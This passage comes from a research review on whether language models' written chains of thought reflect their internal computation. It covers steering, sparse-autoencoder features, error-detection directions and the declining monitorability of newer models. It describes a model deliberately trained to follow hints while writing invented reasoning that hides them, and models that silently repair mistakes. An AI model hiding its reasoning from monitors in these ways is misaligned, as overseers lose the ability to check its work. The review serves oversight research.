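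The researchers then steered the model with the difference between its average activations before "tool" and "no tool" decisions. They tested 100 new examples in each direction. The table shows how many decisions changed at the strongest setting.

| Model and benchmark | Tool call to no tool | No tool to tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
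| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

In their abstract, Esakkiraja and colleagues give the range as 7 to 79%. As a control, they steered with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task, and this changed no decisions. The result is cleaner than that of Cox and colleagues, whose random directions changed many answers.

In one example from Esakkiraja and colleagues, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B reasons that it can't play music and tells the user so. With steering, it still notes that the tool only adjusts the volume, but then decides that the right action is to set the volume to 100. They report that when steering changes a decision, the model often justifies the new decision in its reasoning instead of resisting it. The reasoning also gets longer in most cases.

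The researchers also switched off Qwen's reasoning, and steering then changed fewer decisions. On When2Call, steering produced a tool call in 29% of cases without reasoning and 62% with it. If the decision were final before the reasoning began, and the text had no effect on it, we would expect little difference. Steering may change the decision partly through the text, because a model that has written a weak argument for using the tool then has that argument as input when it decides. A simpler possible explanation is that the researchers steered throughout the output, so a model that wrote more was steered at more tokens.

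Cox and colleagues got a different result when they tried their method on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. The probe's AUC was above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering changed barely more answers than random directions did. They suggest that reasoning models rely more on what they write. But GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought this design needed a different technique, so the failure may come from the method. Given this one failure and the large effects in two other reasoning models, it is too early to say that training for reasoning makes early answers less important.

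### Three calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Probes can detect an answer, but they don't show how the model got it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the features behind individual steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning. The same study found the lookup-table features for adding 36 and 59.

One problem required the square root of 0.64. Features involved in finding that root were active and led to the 0.8 that the model wrote, so the written step matched the computation. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not work out. It wrote a value anyway, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation behind it.

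In the last case, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5 and round down, and the user said they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives exactly 4. The features showed that it had reached 0.8 by working backwards from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5, the reverse of the order in its written reasoning.

These cases show that a model can write the same kind of sentence after doing the calculation it describes, after doing none, or after working in the opposite direction. A reader who can compute the cosine can tell that the model's value is wrong, but not how the model arrived at it. The three examples were hand-picked from one model, so they don't show how often each kind occurs. They do explain why an early answer matters most when it comes from a hint, since the model may then work backward to intermediate steps that fit the hint.

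### What an early answer leaves open

Results from Cox and colleagues show that the text written after an answer is already readable can still have a function. For 50 correct answers per model and task, they either replaced the chain of thought with "..." or made small edits so that it implied the opposite answer.

With the dots, the models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations, so they could usually answer without the text. But on the anachronism task, where the probes were almost perfect, the misleading chain changed between 52% and 78% of answers. The models had an answer before they started writing and could give it without the text, but they usually changed it when the text supported a different one.

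The probe predicted Gemma 2 9B's answers to the sports questions with an AUC of 0.956, but replacing the chain with dots changed 52% of them, about what guessing would produce on yes-or-no questions. The odd format may explain part of the effect, because the same model was right 77.8% of the time when the researchers asked for an answer without reasoning. Still, being able to predict the model's answer early did not mean that the model could reliably give that answer without the written reasoning.

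The tool-calling results also leave room for the model to revise its decision as it reasons. If the readings at the start and end of the reasoning agree in just over 80% of cases, they differ in almost one in five. In those cases, the model may have changed its decision, or the early probe reading may have been wrong. Esakkiraja and colleagues also cite a finding from Lindsey and colleagues that Claude chooses a rhyming word before it writes the rest of a line of verse. The model still has to work out how the rest of the line will lead to that word.

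To separate idle text from useful text, researchers have to follow the probe's reading through the whole chain and compare it with what the model writes. If the reading moves when the model writes "wait, that should be 48", the sentence probably reflects a real change. If the reading was already fixed on 39, the sentence may be for show, although a model could also use it to check an answer that turns out to be right. According to Esakkiraja and colleagues, Boppana and colleagues (2026) use probes this way to distinguish a belief that forms early from reasoning that merely continues afterwards. One practical use is to stop the model once further reasoning is unnecessary.

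### Solving more without written reasoning

All these results depend on how much a model can do before it starts writing, which is changing. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers (2026), examines how training and design affect what a model can solve without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain contains. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and found that newer systems can increasingly solve hard tasks without writing out the intermediate steps.

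One cause is a better base model, meaning the network after its initial training to predict text and before any training as an assistant. Developers measure this by log-perplexity on text that the model has not seen:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens, and a lower value means better prediction. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator thezvi quotes 0.819 for a Microsoft base model and about 0.76 for the OpenAI model that began producing major results in mathematics. If these use natural logarithms, as is usual, the models gave the correct next token an average probability (geometric mean) of about 44% and 47% respectively. The difference is small for each token but accumulates over a text.

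According to thezvi, OpenAI's base models improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of the company's progress in that period came from later training, including training for reasoning. The base models began improving quickly with GPT-5.3. If lower perplexity does make models better at answering without a chain of thought, results from 2024 and 2025 models may understate how often the newest models have an answer before they write out their reasoning.

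draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also reports a strong correlation between the two and asks all leading developers to publish their figures. A correlation across successive models can't settle the cause, because data, size and later training tend to change together. But the link makes sense. A network that predicts "39" well straight after the question must do more of the arithmetic internally.

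A model's architecture can also affect how much it works out before writing. According to draganover, GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, meaning it runs activations through some of the same layers repeatedly before writing a token. Korbak and colleagues base their argument for reading the chain of thought on the limited number of consecutive steps a model can perform in one pass. Looping raises that limit, so the model can finish longer calculations without writing out the intermediate steps. In the month Astra was released, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believed the model did less of its reasoning in visible text.

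Pachocki and his co-authors found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. They call both measures imperfect proxies, but expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more capable. Greater control is not evidence of deception, and in separate tests described by Инк, models with more control were no better at evading a monitor.

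Developers can influence part of this trend. The magazine also describes earlier OpenAI work in which a fairly small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computation, which is expensive for a company that answers millions of requests.

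## Sparse features that are active during reasoning

Cox et al. and Esakkiraja et al. averaged whole activations to get the directions they used for steering, so each direction could mix the decision with anything else that tended to accompany it. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such mixtures, and several teams have used them to look for features connected with written reasoning. Most measured accuracy, text length or the model's confidence, and only one checked whether the chain of thought disclosed what had influenced the answer.

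### Copying features between prompts

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, studied the open models Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. For each GSM8K problem they wrote two prompts. One gave three examples with step-by-step solutions before the problem, and the other gave only the problem. They recorded activations in each model's second layer at the last token of each prompt, and trained separate autoencoders on the activations from the two kinds of prompt.

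They then ran the model on the plain prompt and replaced some of its feature values with those from the prompt with examples. The decoder turned the mixture back into activations, and the rest of the model ran as usual. They measured the effect on the right answer:

change = log p(right answer, after copying) − log p(right answer, before)

The table shows roughly how this changed as the number of copied features increased, up to 128. The dictionaries had either four or eight times as many features as the activations have dimensions.

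| Dictionary | Pythia-70M | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | Falls to about −8 | +2.5 with two features, later +1.8 |
| 8 times | Falls to about −3 | +3.2 with two features, later +2.4 |

If these are natural logarithms, a change of +3.2 makes the right answer about 25 times as likely. That could be a rise from 0.001% to 0.025%, and the model would still almost never answer correctly. Chen and colleagues don't report how many problems either model solved, so we can't tell whether copying features corrected any wrong answers. Lanham and colleagues found that models with fewer than 13 billion parameters benefited little from written reasoning, which is a reason to expect few such corrections.

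The comparison with random features is also puzzling. The researchers normally copied the features whose values differed most between the two prompts. As a control, they copied the same number of features drawn at random from the whole dictionary, and in the larger model this often worked better. In one example, the model's confidence in the right answer rises from 1.2 to 4.3. The researchers conclude that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features.

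The smaller dictionary for Pythia-2.8B has about 10,000 features, most of them inactive at any one time, so two features drawn at random would usually be inactive under both prompts, and copying them would change nothing. If the model still became more confident, the cause may instead have been the replacement of its real activations with the autoencoder's approximation. Running the model on the approximation without copying any features would test this, but the researchers don't report such a control. They also don't specify which of the two autoencoders they used for the copying. If they used a different autoencoder for each prompt, feature 500 in one dictionary would be unrelated to feature 500 in the other, and choosing the features that differed most would be close to choosing at random.

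Chen and colleagues also measured sparsity, the share of activation values close to zero. The prompt with worked examples produced sparser activations in both models, and the effect was stronger in the larger one. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 describe 50 features for each kind of prompt and tested how well the descriptions predicted where the features were active. In Pythia-2.8B, the average score was 0.056 with worked examples and −0.013 without. The difference was statistically significant, but a perfect score is 1, so the descriptions had almost no predictive value in either case.

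The researchers conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful in sufficiently large models. In their preprint they claim "a clear scale threshold", which they reduce to a contrast between the two sizes in the published version. Neither version tests faithfulness in the sense used here. The researchers took the activations before the model had written anything, so there was no chain of thought to compare with the computation. They measured confidence in the right answer, which worked examples could raise just by showing the model what kind of answer to give. A model that silently computed 39 and then wrote an unrelated justification could score equally well. Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to keep known right answers out of a faithfulness test applies here.

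### Starting the reasoning with one feature

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, tried to make a model reason without asking it to. They gave each model 1,000 GSM8K questions under two instructions, one to answer directly without explanation and one to think step by step. They looked for features whose values at the first generated token differed most between the two, tested the candidates one at a time, and kept those that helped. They then told the model to answer directly and turned the chosen features up at the first generated token only:

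a' = a + α × (average size of a)

Here a is the feature's value before the autoencoder sets small or negative values to zero, and α is the steering strength. They decoded the features with and without steering and added only the difference to the model's real activations, rather than replacing those activations with the autoencoder's approximation. Most of the autoencoder's error therefore cancels out, which avoids the problem that may have affected the Pythia results.

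The experiments covered six models from three families. One feature was steered in each of the two Llama models, five in each Qwen model, and ten in each Gemma model. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, steered | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
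| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

Steering helped every model a lot, but only Qwen3-0.6B did better with steering than with a chain-of-thought prompt, by just 0.9 points. On a logic task from BIG-Bench Hard, both Gemma models did better with steering than with the prompt, while the other four models scored 6 to 16 points lower with steering.

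On GPQA, steering beat the chain-of-thought prompt in five of the six models, but the comparison looks unfair. With the prompt, three models averaged 495 to 510 tokens with little variation, which suggests that a limit of about 512 tokens cut off many chains before they reached an answer. Their accuracy was between 15.6% and 19.7%, worse than guessing among four options. The same limit may have lowered the Qwen models' scores with the prompt on GSM8K, where steering came closest to matching the prompt.

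The choice of feature mattered. Steering randomly chosen active features in Llama-3.1-8B gave an average accuracy of 26.1%, barely above the 24.5% without steering. Steering with the average difference between activations under the two instructions raised the same model's accuracy to 68.4%, almost as much as the single feature did. But this method had no real effect on Qwen3-4B (34.6%) and only a small one on Gemma-3-4B (16.2%).

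The steered models wrote out steps too, so these results don't show that turning up a feature can give a model the benefit of reasoning without written steps. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B's most likely first tokens were dollar signs and numbers. With steering, the most likely first token was "Let", a common way to begin an explanation, and the average answer grew from 17 tokens to 83. The feature seems to start the written reasoning, which may well produce the gain.

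The study does show that a model doesn't need to be told to reason, and that much of the usual text is unnecessary. Llama-3.3-70B kept most of its accuracy with a fifth as many tokens. Researchers could test whether the remaining steps are necessary by steering the feature and forcing the model to answer immediately. One existing comparison comes close to this test. On the BIG-Bench Hard task, adding the average difference to Llama-3.1-8B raised its accuracy from 50.8% to 56% while its answers stayed at three tokens, too short to include written steps. But that gain was about five points in a single run, compared with 49 points for the steered feature on GSM8K.

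In the reverse experiment, He, Xiong and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the chain-of-thought prompt and subtracted 25 reasoning features throughout the prompt and the output. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, while the text grew from 421 to 479 tokens. The researchers take this as evidence that the features contribute to reasoning. The drop in accuracy may also be due to general damage to the model, since they don't report what happens after subtracting 25 other features.

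The Llama-3.1-8B feature was more active early in the output when the prompt asked for a chain of thought, although the correlation was weak (0.14). Among answers to the same kind of prompt, its activity was almost unrelated to whether the answer was right. Steering it had much less effect when the steering began after the first token, and added little when the model was already reasoning. The feature therefore acts more to start reasoning than to adjust it. The study measured accuracy and length and included no hints or inserted mistakes, so we can't tell from it whether the shorter reasoning is more or less faithful than the longer kind.

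### Features for doubt and reflection

A reasoning model already writes a long chain of thought, so researchers are interested in changing what it contains. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) looked for features in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's output. They compared R1's reasoning with ordinary written solutions to the same problems and chose ten words that were much more common in R1's text and that people use when thinking aloud. Such words express uncertainty ("perhaps"), reflection ("however") or exploration ("alternatively").

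They then scored each of the 65,536 features in their autoencoder by how much more active it was near these words than elsewhere:

score = (share near the ten words) × H^0.7 − (share elsewhere)

A feature's share is its average activation divided by the total for all features. H runs from 0 to 1 and measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words. Suppose a feature has 0.4% of the activation near the words and 0.1% elsewhere. If it responds equally to all ten, H is 1 and the score is 0.3 percentage points. If it responds mostly to a few of them and H is 0.5, the score drops to about 0.15. The score therefore favours features that are active around many kinds of hesitation over those that respond only to "perhaps". However, a high-scoring feature could still represent the style of writing rather than the thinking behind it.

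The researchers examined the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. GPT-4o grouped these by how steering them changed the text. One group was self-correction and backtracking, which could affect how a model handles an inserted mistake. The researchers tried all 46 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, then ran fuller tests on the nine that raised accuracy most and one that shortened the output. The table shows the seven features they report, with majority-vote accuracy over four answers and average reasoning length in thousands of tokens. AIME is a competition for strong high-school students.

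| Feature turned up | AIME 2024 accuracy | MATH-500 accuracy | GPQA accuracy | AIME 2024 length | MATH-500 length | GPQA length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12.4 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11.1 | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 14.7 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| 16441 | 60.0% | 95.0% | 54.0% | 14.0 | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 14.1 | 4.7 | 9.0 |
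| 25953 | 60.0% | 94.2% | 53.0% | 12.8 | 4.2 | 8.1 |
| 46691 | 56.7% | 94.2% | 54.0% | 14.0 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12.0 | 3.6 | 7.5 |

Six of the seven features raised accuracy on all three benchmarks, but most of the gains were small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the largest improvement, 13.4 points, amounts to four extra problems. The gains on MATH-500 are probably inflated, because the researchers chose most of the features for their performance on that benchmark.

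Galichin and colleagues write that turning up these features improves performance by 2.2% and lengthens the reasoning by 20.5%. On MATH-500, these figures come from two different features. The 2.2% improvement came from feature 4395, which made the reasoning only about 5% longer. The 20.5% increase in length came from feature 16778, which raised accuracy by 0.8 points. Feature 61104 had the best AIME score and made the reasoning shorter on every benchmark. Five of the seven features produced both longer reasoning and better answers, but the two can occur separately.

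In the 2025 preprint, longer reasoning did not always come with higher accuracy. The preprint scored single answers and tested four other features, all of which lengthened the reasoning on every benchmark. Feature 15136 raised accuracy on AIME from 46.6% to 60.0%, but lowered it on MATH-500 from 91.0% to 89.6% and on GPQA from 54.0% to 50.5%. Feature 62777 lowered GPQA accuracy to 48.5%. The unsteered model scored 54.0% on GPQA in the preprint but 50.0% in the published version, where the best steered result was 54.0%. Because the baseline differs this much between two versions of the same test, gains of 1 to 4 points on GPQA are weak evidence that steering improves accuracy.

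The study measured accuracy and length, but not faithfulness. In the example that gave the paper its title, the model converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates and gets the right answer in about 1,500 tokens. With a feature turned up, it takes about 2,000 tokens to reach the same answer and adds that it has checked the result "using different methods". We can't tell from the extra text whether the checking influenced the answer. An intervention that makes a model write more about doubt could make the chain look more careful without making it a better account of the computation.

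The researchers also tested where these features come from. They trained an autoencoder on the base Llama model, then continued training it after switching to the reasoning model's activations, to R1's reasoning text, or to both. They counted a feature as present if the autoencoder had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. None of the 46 features was present at the start, and at most 4% appeared after switching only the model or only the text. After switching both, 51% or 60% appeared, depending on which was switched first. This suggests that training for reasoning creates many of these features or makes them much easier to find. The features that He, Xiong and colleagues found already exist in ordinary models, so what starts a chain of thought may differ from what produces hesitation and checking within it.

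### A model trained to hide its hints

To link features directly to faithfulness, researchers need a model whose chain of thought is known to omit something. Singhal and Kumar (2026), in *Believe it or Not*, made one from Gemma 3 1B, a model with 1 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning to make it follow answer hints in multiple-choice questions while inventing plausible reasoning. Its accuracy was 98% with hints and 38% without, and it never mentioned a hint. Anthropic's earlier experiment had produced similar behavior as a side effect, but Singhal and Kumar produced it deliberately to study what it looked like inside the network.

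The researchers used an existing cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary of features for the original Gemma model. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it uses features from one layer to predict what several later layers will compute. Because it was trained only on the original model, it should make larger errors wherever the new training has changed the computation. They could therefore look for changes without training a new dictionary.

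The errors were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two features, one in layer 12 and one in layer 15, were active on every test prompt in the retrained model and on none in the original. Singhal and Kumar call these candidate parts of a hiding circuit. But activity alone doesn't establish what a feature does, and these could just as well belong to a new answer format. Ablating them would show whether the model then begins to mention hints or stops following them.

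The pattern of errors was also almost the same for right and wrong hints, with a correlation of 0.971. Singhal and Kumar take this as proof that the model has learned a way of concealing hints that doesn't depend on their content. Their own results suggest the simpler explanation that most of the change from training has nothing to do with hints, which would make the errors look similar whichever hint the prompt contains. The part of the signal specific to hints was about a tenth the size of the total change from training, and the dictionary couldn't distinguish reading a hint from a harmless change of format.

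This study did measure disclosure, and it shows that a model can have high accuracy and a disclosure rate of zero. It also shows that a dictionary built for the original model can reveal that something has changed and roughly where, but not that the change involves hiding hints. An overseer who didn't already know about the hints would struggle to tell this model from one that had learned to format its answers differently.

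Even this limited success may not carry over to models that learn the habit during ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models, some built from the same Gemma 3 1B, that were each trained for one narrow purpose, such as treating false facts about baking as true or giving risky financial advice. The researchers compared each model's activations with the original's on the first five tokens of random web text. When they steered the baking model with the difference, it wrote about recipes in response to unrelated requests. An automated investigator with access to these differences was more than 30 times better at identifying details of the training than one that could only chat with the models.

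The researchers suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, since all the training examples have something in common. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, though the model sometimes learned its intended purpose less well. None of the 33 models had learned to hide hints, so the warning applies to Singhal and Kumar's model only by analogy. But a company's training changes a model in many ways, so concealment learned along the way could leave a fainter trace among many more unrelated changes. The dictionary already failed to isolate concealment in a model trained for little else.

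## Features that make a model notice or ignore a mistake

Turning up a feature might make a model correct more mistakes, or it might only make the model write "wait" more often. To tell which, researchers have to insert a mistake, steer the model, and check both the final answer and whether the text mentions a correction. Several teams have steered directions or features linked to self-correction, but each measured only part of this, so it is hard to sort their results into following the mistake, silent repair, open repair and other wrong answers.

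### A direction for detecting errors

*finding an error detection feature in deepseek r1* describes a weekend project on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output. The researcher had the model solve maths problems, cut each chain of thought at a natural break about halfway through, and made a copy in which only the last number was changed, to a wrong one. For the pen problem, the original might end with "4 × 12 = 48." and the altered copy with "4 × 12 = 46."

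The researcher then compared the model's logits at the end of each copy for words that often begin a correction, such as "Wait", "But" and "Actually". Of about 49,000 pairs, the researcher kept the roughly 21,000 in which the mistake raised these logits by more than 3 on average. If no other logit changes, an increase of 3 multiplies a word's odds by about 20. The direction therefore comes only from mistakes that the model was likely to point out, and mostly excludes those it would have followed or silently repaired.

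To find where the model registers the mistake, the researcher copied activations from the chains with a mistake into the chains without one, a layer at a time. Copying layer 20 reproduced most of the difference in logits. The researcher then took the difference between the average activations of the two kinds of chain at that layer, and copied only the part of each activation that lies along this direction:

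x_clean' = x_clean + ((x_mistake − x_clean) · d) d

Here d is the direction, scaled to length 1. This one component also reproduced most of the difference. In the last step, the model wrote freely while the researcher held the component at a fixed value c, which is called clamping:

x' = x + (c − x · d) d

Clamping sets the component of every activation along the doubt direction d to the same value c, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount to each activation. If d is (1, 0) and c is 3, the activation (0.1, 2.0) becomes (3, 2.0). When the researcher set c to about the average for chains with a mistake, the model began correcting steps that were right. When c was about the average for clean chains, the model ignored real mistakes. Clamping also worked outside maths, where it stopped the model from objecting to a statement that the capital of France is Tokyo.

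Two findings suggest that the direction does more than make words like "Wait" more likely. It does promote such words directly, but the researcher found that most of its effect passed through later layers. Holding the direction low also made the model drop the correction altogether, rather than begin it with another word. When the value was set too high, the model tended to interrupt itself mid-sentence.

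The direction becomes active at the wrong number itself, before the model has written anything in response, and fades as the text continues. In chains that the model wrote without interference, the highest activity the researcher found was on a clear mistake that the model never corrected. The researcher infers that the direction detects errors and that a separate process controls whether the model corrects them. If so, a monitor could use the direction to find mistakes that the text doesn't acknowledge. That would require knowing how often the direction misses mistakes or becomes active on correct steps, which the researcher did not have time to measure.

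The write-up gives examples of clamping but no success rates. It also doesn't distinguish between following the mistake and silently correcting it, and the model would appear to have ignored the mistake in both cases.

### Directions for backtracking

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied self-correction more systematically in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*. They used three models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, all trained on R1's output, and 500 tasks in ten categories, including logic, probability and spatial reasoning. GPT-4o labelled passages in the chains of thought by what the model was doing, such as expressing uncertainty or backtracking (abandoning the current approach and trying another).

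The researchers computed a direction for backtracking at every layer by averaging the activations over the backtracking passages, including the token just before each one, and subtracting the average over all the text. They then chose a layer where adding the direction would strongly change the model's next-token predictions. On 50 new tasks, adding the direction made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

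Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, investigated where such a direction comes from. They gave the same reasoning text to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's output and to the base model it was built from. In each model, they averaged the activations about 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking began, usually at the start of the previous sentence. The resulting directions were similar (cosine similarity 0.74). Both made the reasoning model backtrack about equally, but neither had this effect on the base model.

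Ward and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning gave a new use to a direction that already existed in the base model. This seems to conflict with Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, who found that none of their 46 features for hesitation and reflection existed in the base model. They could both be right if the base model already represents something that often comes before a change of approach, such as a difficulty in the argument, but the features for acting on it appear only with training.

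It is unclear what the direction represents. It doesn't directly make words such as "wait" or "but" more likely. It is active throughout the text, even where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks when it is inactive. The direction can therefore be used to cause backtracking but not to detect it, and Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that lead to backtracking. They also found that adding random noise to the activations made the model write "wait" more often, though much less than adding the direction did. Some of the backtracking that steering produces could therefore come from disturbing the activations, whatever the direction.

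Larger models have related features. Goodfire's *under the hood of a reasoning model* describes backtracking features in a sparse autoencoder trained on the full R1. But more backtracking may not produce more right answers, because a model can also abandon an approach that was working. Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the text was backtracking, and Ward and colleagues counted the words "wait" and "hmm". Both groups steered models on ordinary problems with no inserted mistake, so their results don't show which of the four outcomes would become more common. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports that turning up each of three features that looked relevant to reasoning lowered Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on GPQA, in one case from 37.9% to 13.6%.

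### Recovering from steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (ICML 2026), McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues studied whether a model corrects itself when steering pushes it off topic. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while turning up a feature for body positions. The model began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The second attempt was mostly on topic but included a stray reference to Snell's law, which is about light.

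The mistakes in this study are topic drift caused by steering, not arithmetic mistakes inserted into a chain of thought, and Llama-3.3-70B is not a reasoning model. The study is still useful because it tests whether particular features contribute to self-correction and compares them with randomly chosen features.

The researchers asked models 38 practical questions while steering them with many unrelated features. They set each feature's strength so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100. Claude 4.5 Haiku divided each response into attempts wherever the model explicitly started over, and scored every attempt. Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of responses, and its last attempt scored higher than its first in 3.8% of responses. Four smaller models improved this way in less than 1% of responses. Without steering, no model started over in any of 7,892 trials.

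To find features linked to self-correction, McKenzie and colleagues paired each question with the model's normal answer and then with an answer to a different question. They found 26 candidate features whose activity differed between the two sets of pairs. They then set all 26 to zero while steering the model off topic as before. As a control, they did the same with three sets of 26 random features that were active about as often and as strongly.

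| Features set to zero | Responses with a new attempt | Responses that improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| The 26 candidates | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features | 7.9% | 4.2% |

Ablating the candidate features reduced repeated attempts by 25% in relative terms, while ablating random features didn't reduce them at all. The effect is specific to the chosen set, but most repeated attempts remained. The set is mixed. Eighteen of the features were more active when the answer didn't match the question, and eight were less active. Their automatically generated labels include hesitation in speech and acknowledgements sections in academic papers. The researchers avoid calling the set a monitoring circuit.

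They repeated the test on 20 new questions, with about 240 responses in each condition. The number of responses that improved after a new attempt fell from about 12 to about 9 when they ablated all 26 features, and to 7 or 8 when they ablated only one of the two groups. These decreases are in the same direction as the main result, but the numbers are too small to show which group matters more.

Another experiment tested whether the model needs an internal signal of the disturbance before it will start over. The researchers copied the beginning of off-topic responses into the same model without steering and let it continue. It started over in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on how much text they copied, and about 95% of those new attempts were improvements. In comparable runs with steering, it started over in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of the new attempts were improvements. Reading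 the off-topic text was therefore enough to prompt a correction. The same could be true of an inserted "4 × 12 = 46", since the model can read that mistake too.

The text of a correction seemed to help the model stay on topic afterward. With steering still on, continuations scored 8.7 on average with no text before them and 30.4 after an on-topic passage that the researchers supplied. The model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. The supplied passages were as long as the corrected text, so length doesn't explain the difference. The wording of the correction may be especially helpful, or writing it may change something else in the model.

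A plain instruction had a larger effect on self-correction than the 26 features did. When the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, it started over in 31.7% of responses, but the proportion of new attempts that helped stayed about the same. Training a smaller Llama model on examples of self-correction also produced more new attempts without making them more successful.

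McKenzie and colleagues counted only open repairs. They also tried to measure silent ones with a judge that looked for a gradual return to the topic, but the judge was unreliable. A person gave an average of 3.3 to responses that the judge had rated at least 8 out of 10 for recovery. They therefore can't rule out that some of the new attempts that disappeared after ablation became silent repairs.

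### Silent repairs and the critique vector

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of whether a direction can move a model between following a mistake and repairing it. GPT-5 wrote the beginning of a solution to each problem, ending in an arithmetic mistake. The researchers placed this text at the start of a reasoning model's thinking, then let the model finish thinking and write a response. They tested Qwen3-4B and three models trained on R1's output, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

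The R1-trained models often carried the mistake through to the end of their thinking and then gave the right answer. In the pen problem, such a model would conclude 37 in its thinking, then write "4 × 12 = 48" in its response and answer 39 without mentioning the change. This happened in 55% to 78% of cases on GSM8K, while the models corrected the mistake within their thinking in less than 6%. Qwen3-4B reached the right result in its thinking in 42.7% of cases, and in 20.1% it did so only in its response.

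Phan and colleagues call the first pattern hidden self-correction. It is a silent repair in which the thinking points to a different answer, but the response usually shows a correct calculation. Someone who reads only the response would see a sound solution. They identified corrections in the thinking by checking whether it ended with the right result, so some of those corrections could be silent repairs too.

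They then varied the conditions. The table shows how often the thinking ended with the wrong result but the answer was right.

| Condition on GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | R1-trained 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted mistake only | 20% | 74% |
| "Wait" added to the thinking | 3% | 30% |
| Thinking closed right after the mistake | 81% | 80% |
| Question hidden | 12% | 67% |
| Response starts by referring to the thinking | 12% | 63% |

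When the researchers closed the thinking right after the mistake, both models gave the right answer about 80% of the time. So the large difference between them in the first row seems to come from when they correct the mistake, not whether they can. Adding "Wait" gave the models another chance to correct the mistake while thinking, so fewer corrections appeared only in the response.

The researchers hid the question to check whether the models were just solving the problem again from scratch. The models still repaired the mistakes, which the researchers take as evidence that the models detect them internally. But in the researchers' example, the thinking still contains both numbers from the wrong sum, so the model could redo the sum without having detected the mistake.

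To find a direction for this behaviour, Phan and colleagues compared two runs on each of 1,000 training questions. In one the thinking was wrong and in the other it was right, but both gave the right answer. They averaged the activations over each response and took the difference:

v = average of (h_mistake − h_normal)

They call v the critique vector. Since both responses give the right answer, v can't simply represent that answer. It could still represent something other than error detection, such as the style of GPT-5's text. Comparing repaired mistakes with followed ones would remove much of this difference, since the thinking contains a mistake in both cases. The researchers report that activations differ between those cases too, but they calculated v from the first comparison.

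The words that v promotes most include "Wait" and "however" in the 32-billion-parameter model, and "wrongly" and "Nope" in Qwen3-4B. So v promotes words a model would use to point out a mistake, even though it was derived from cases where the model corrected a mistake without mentioning it.

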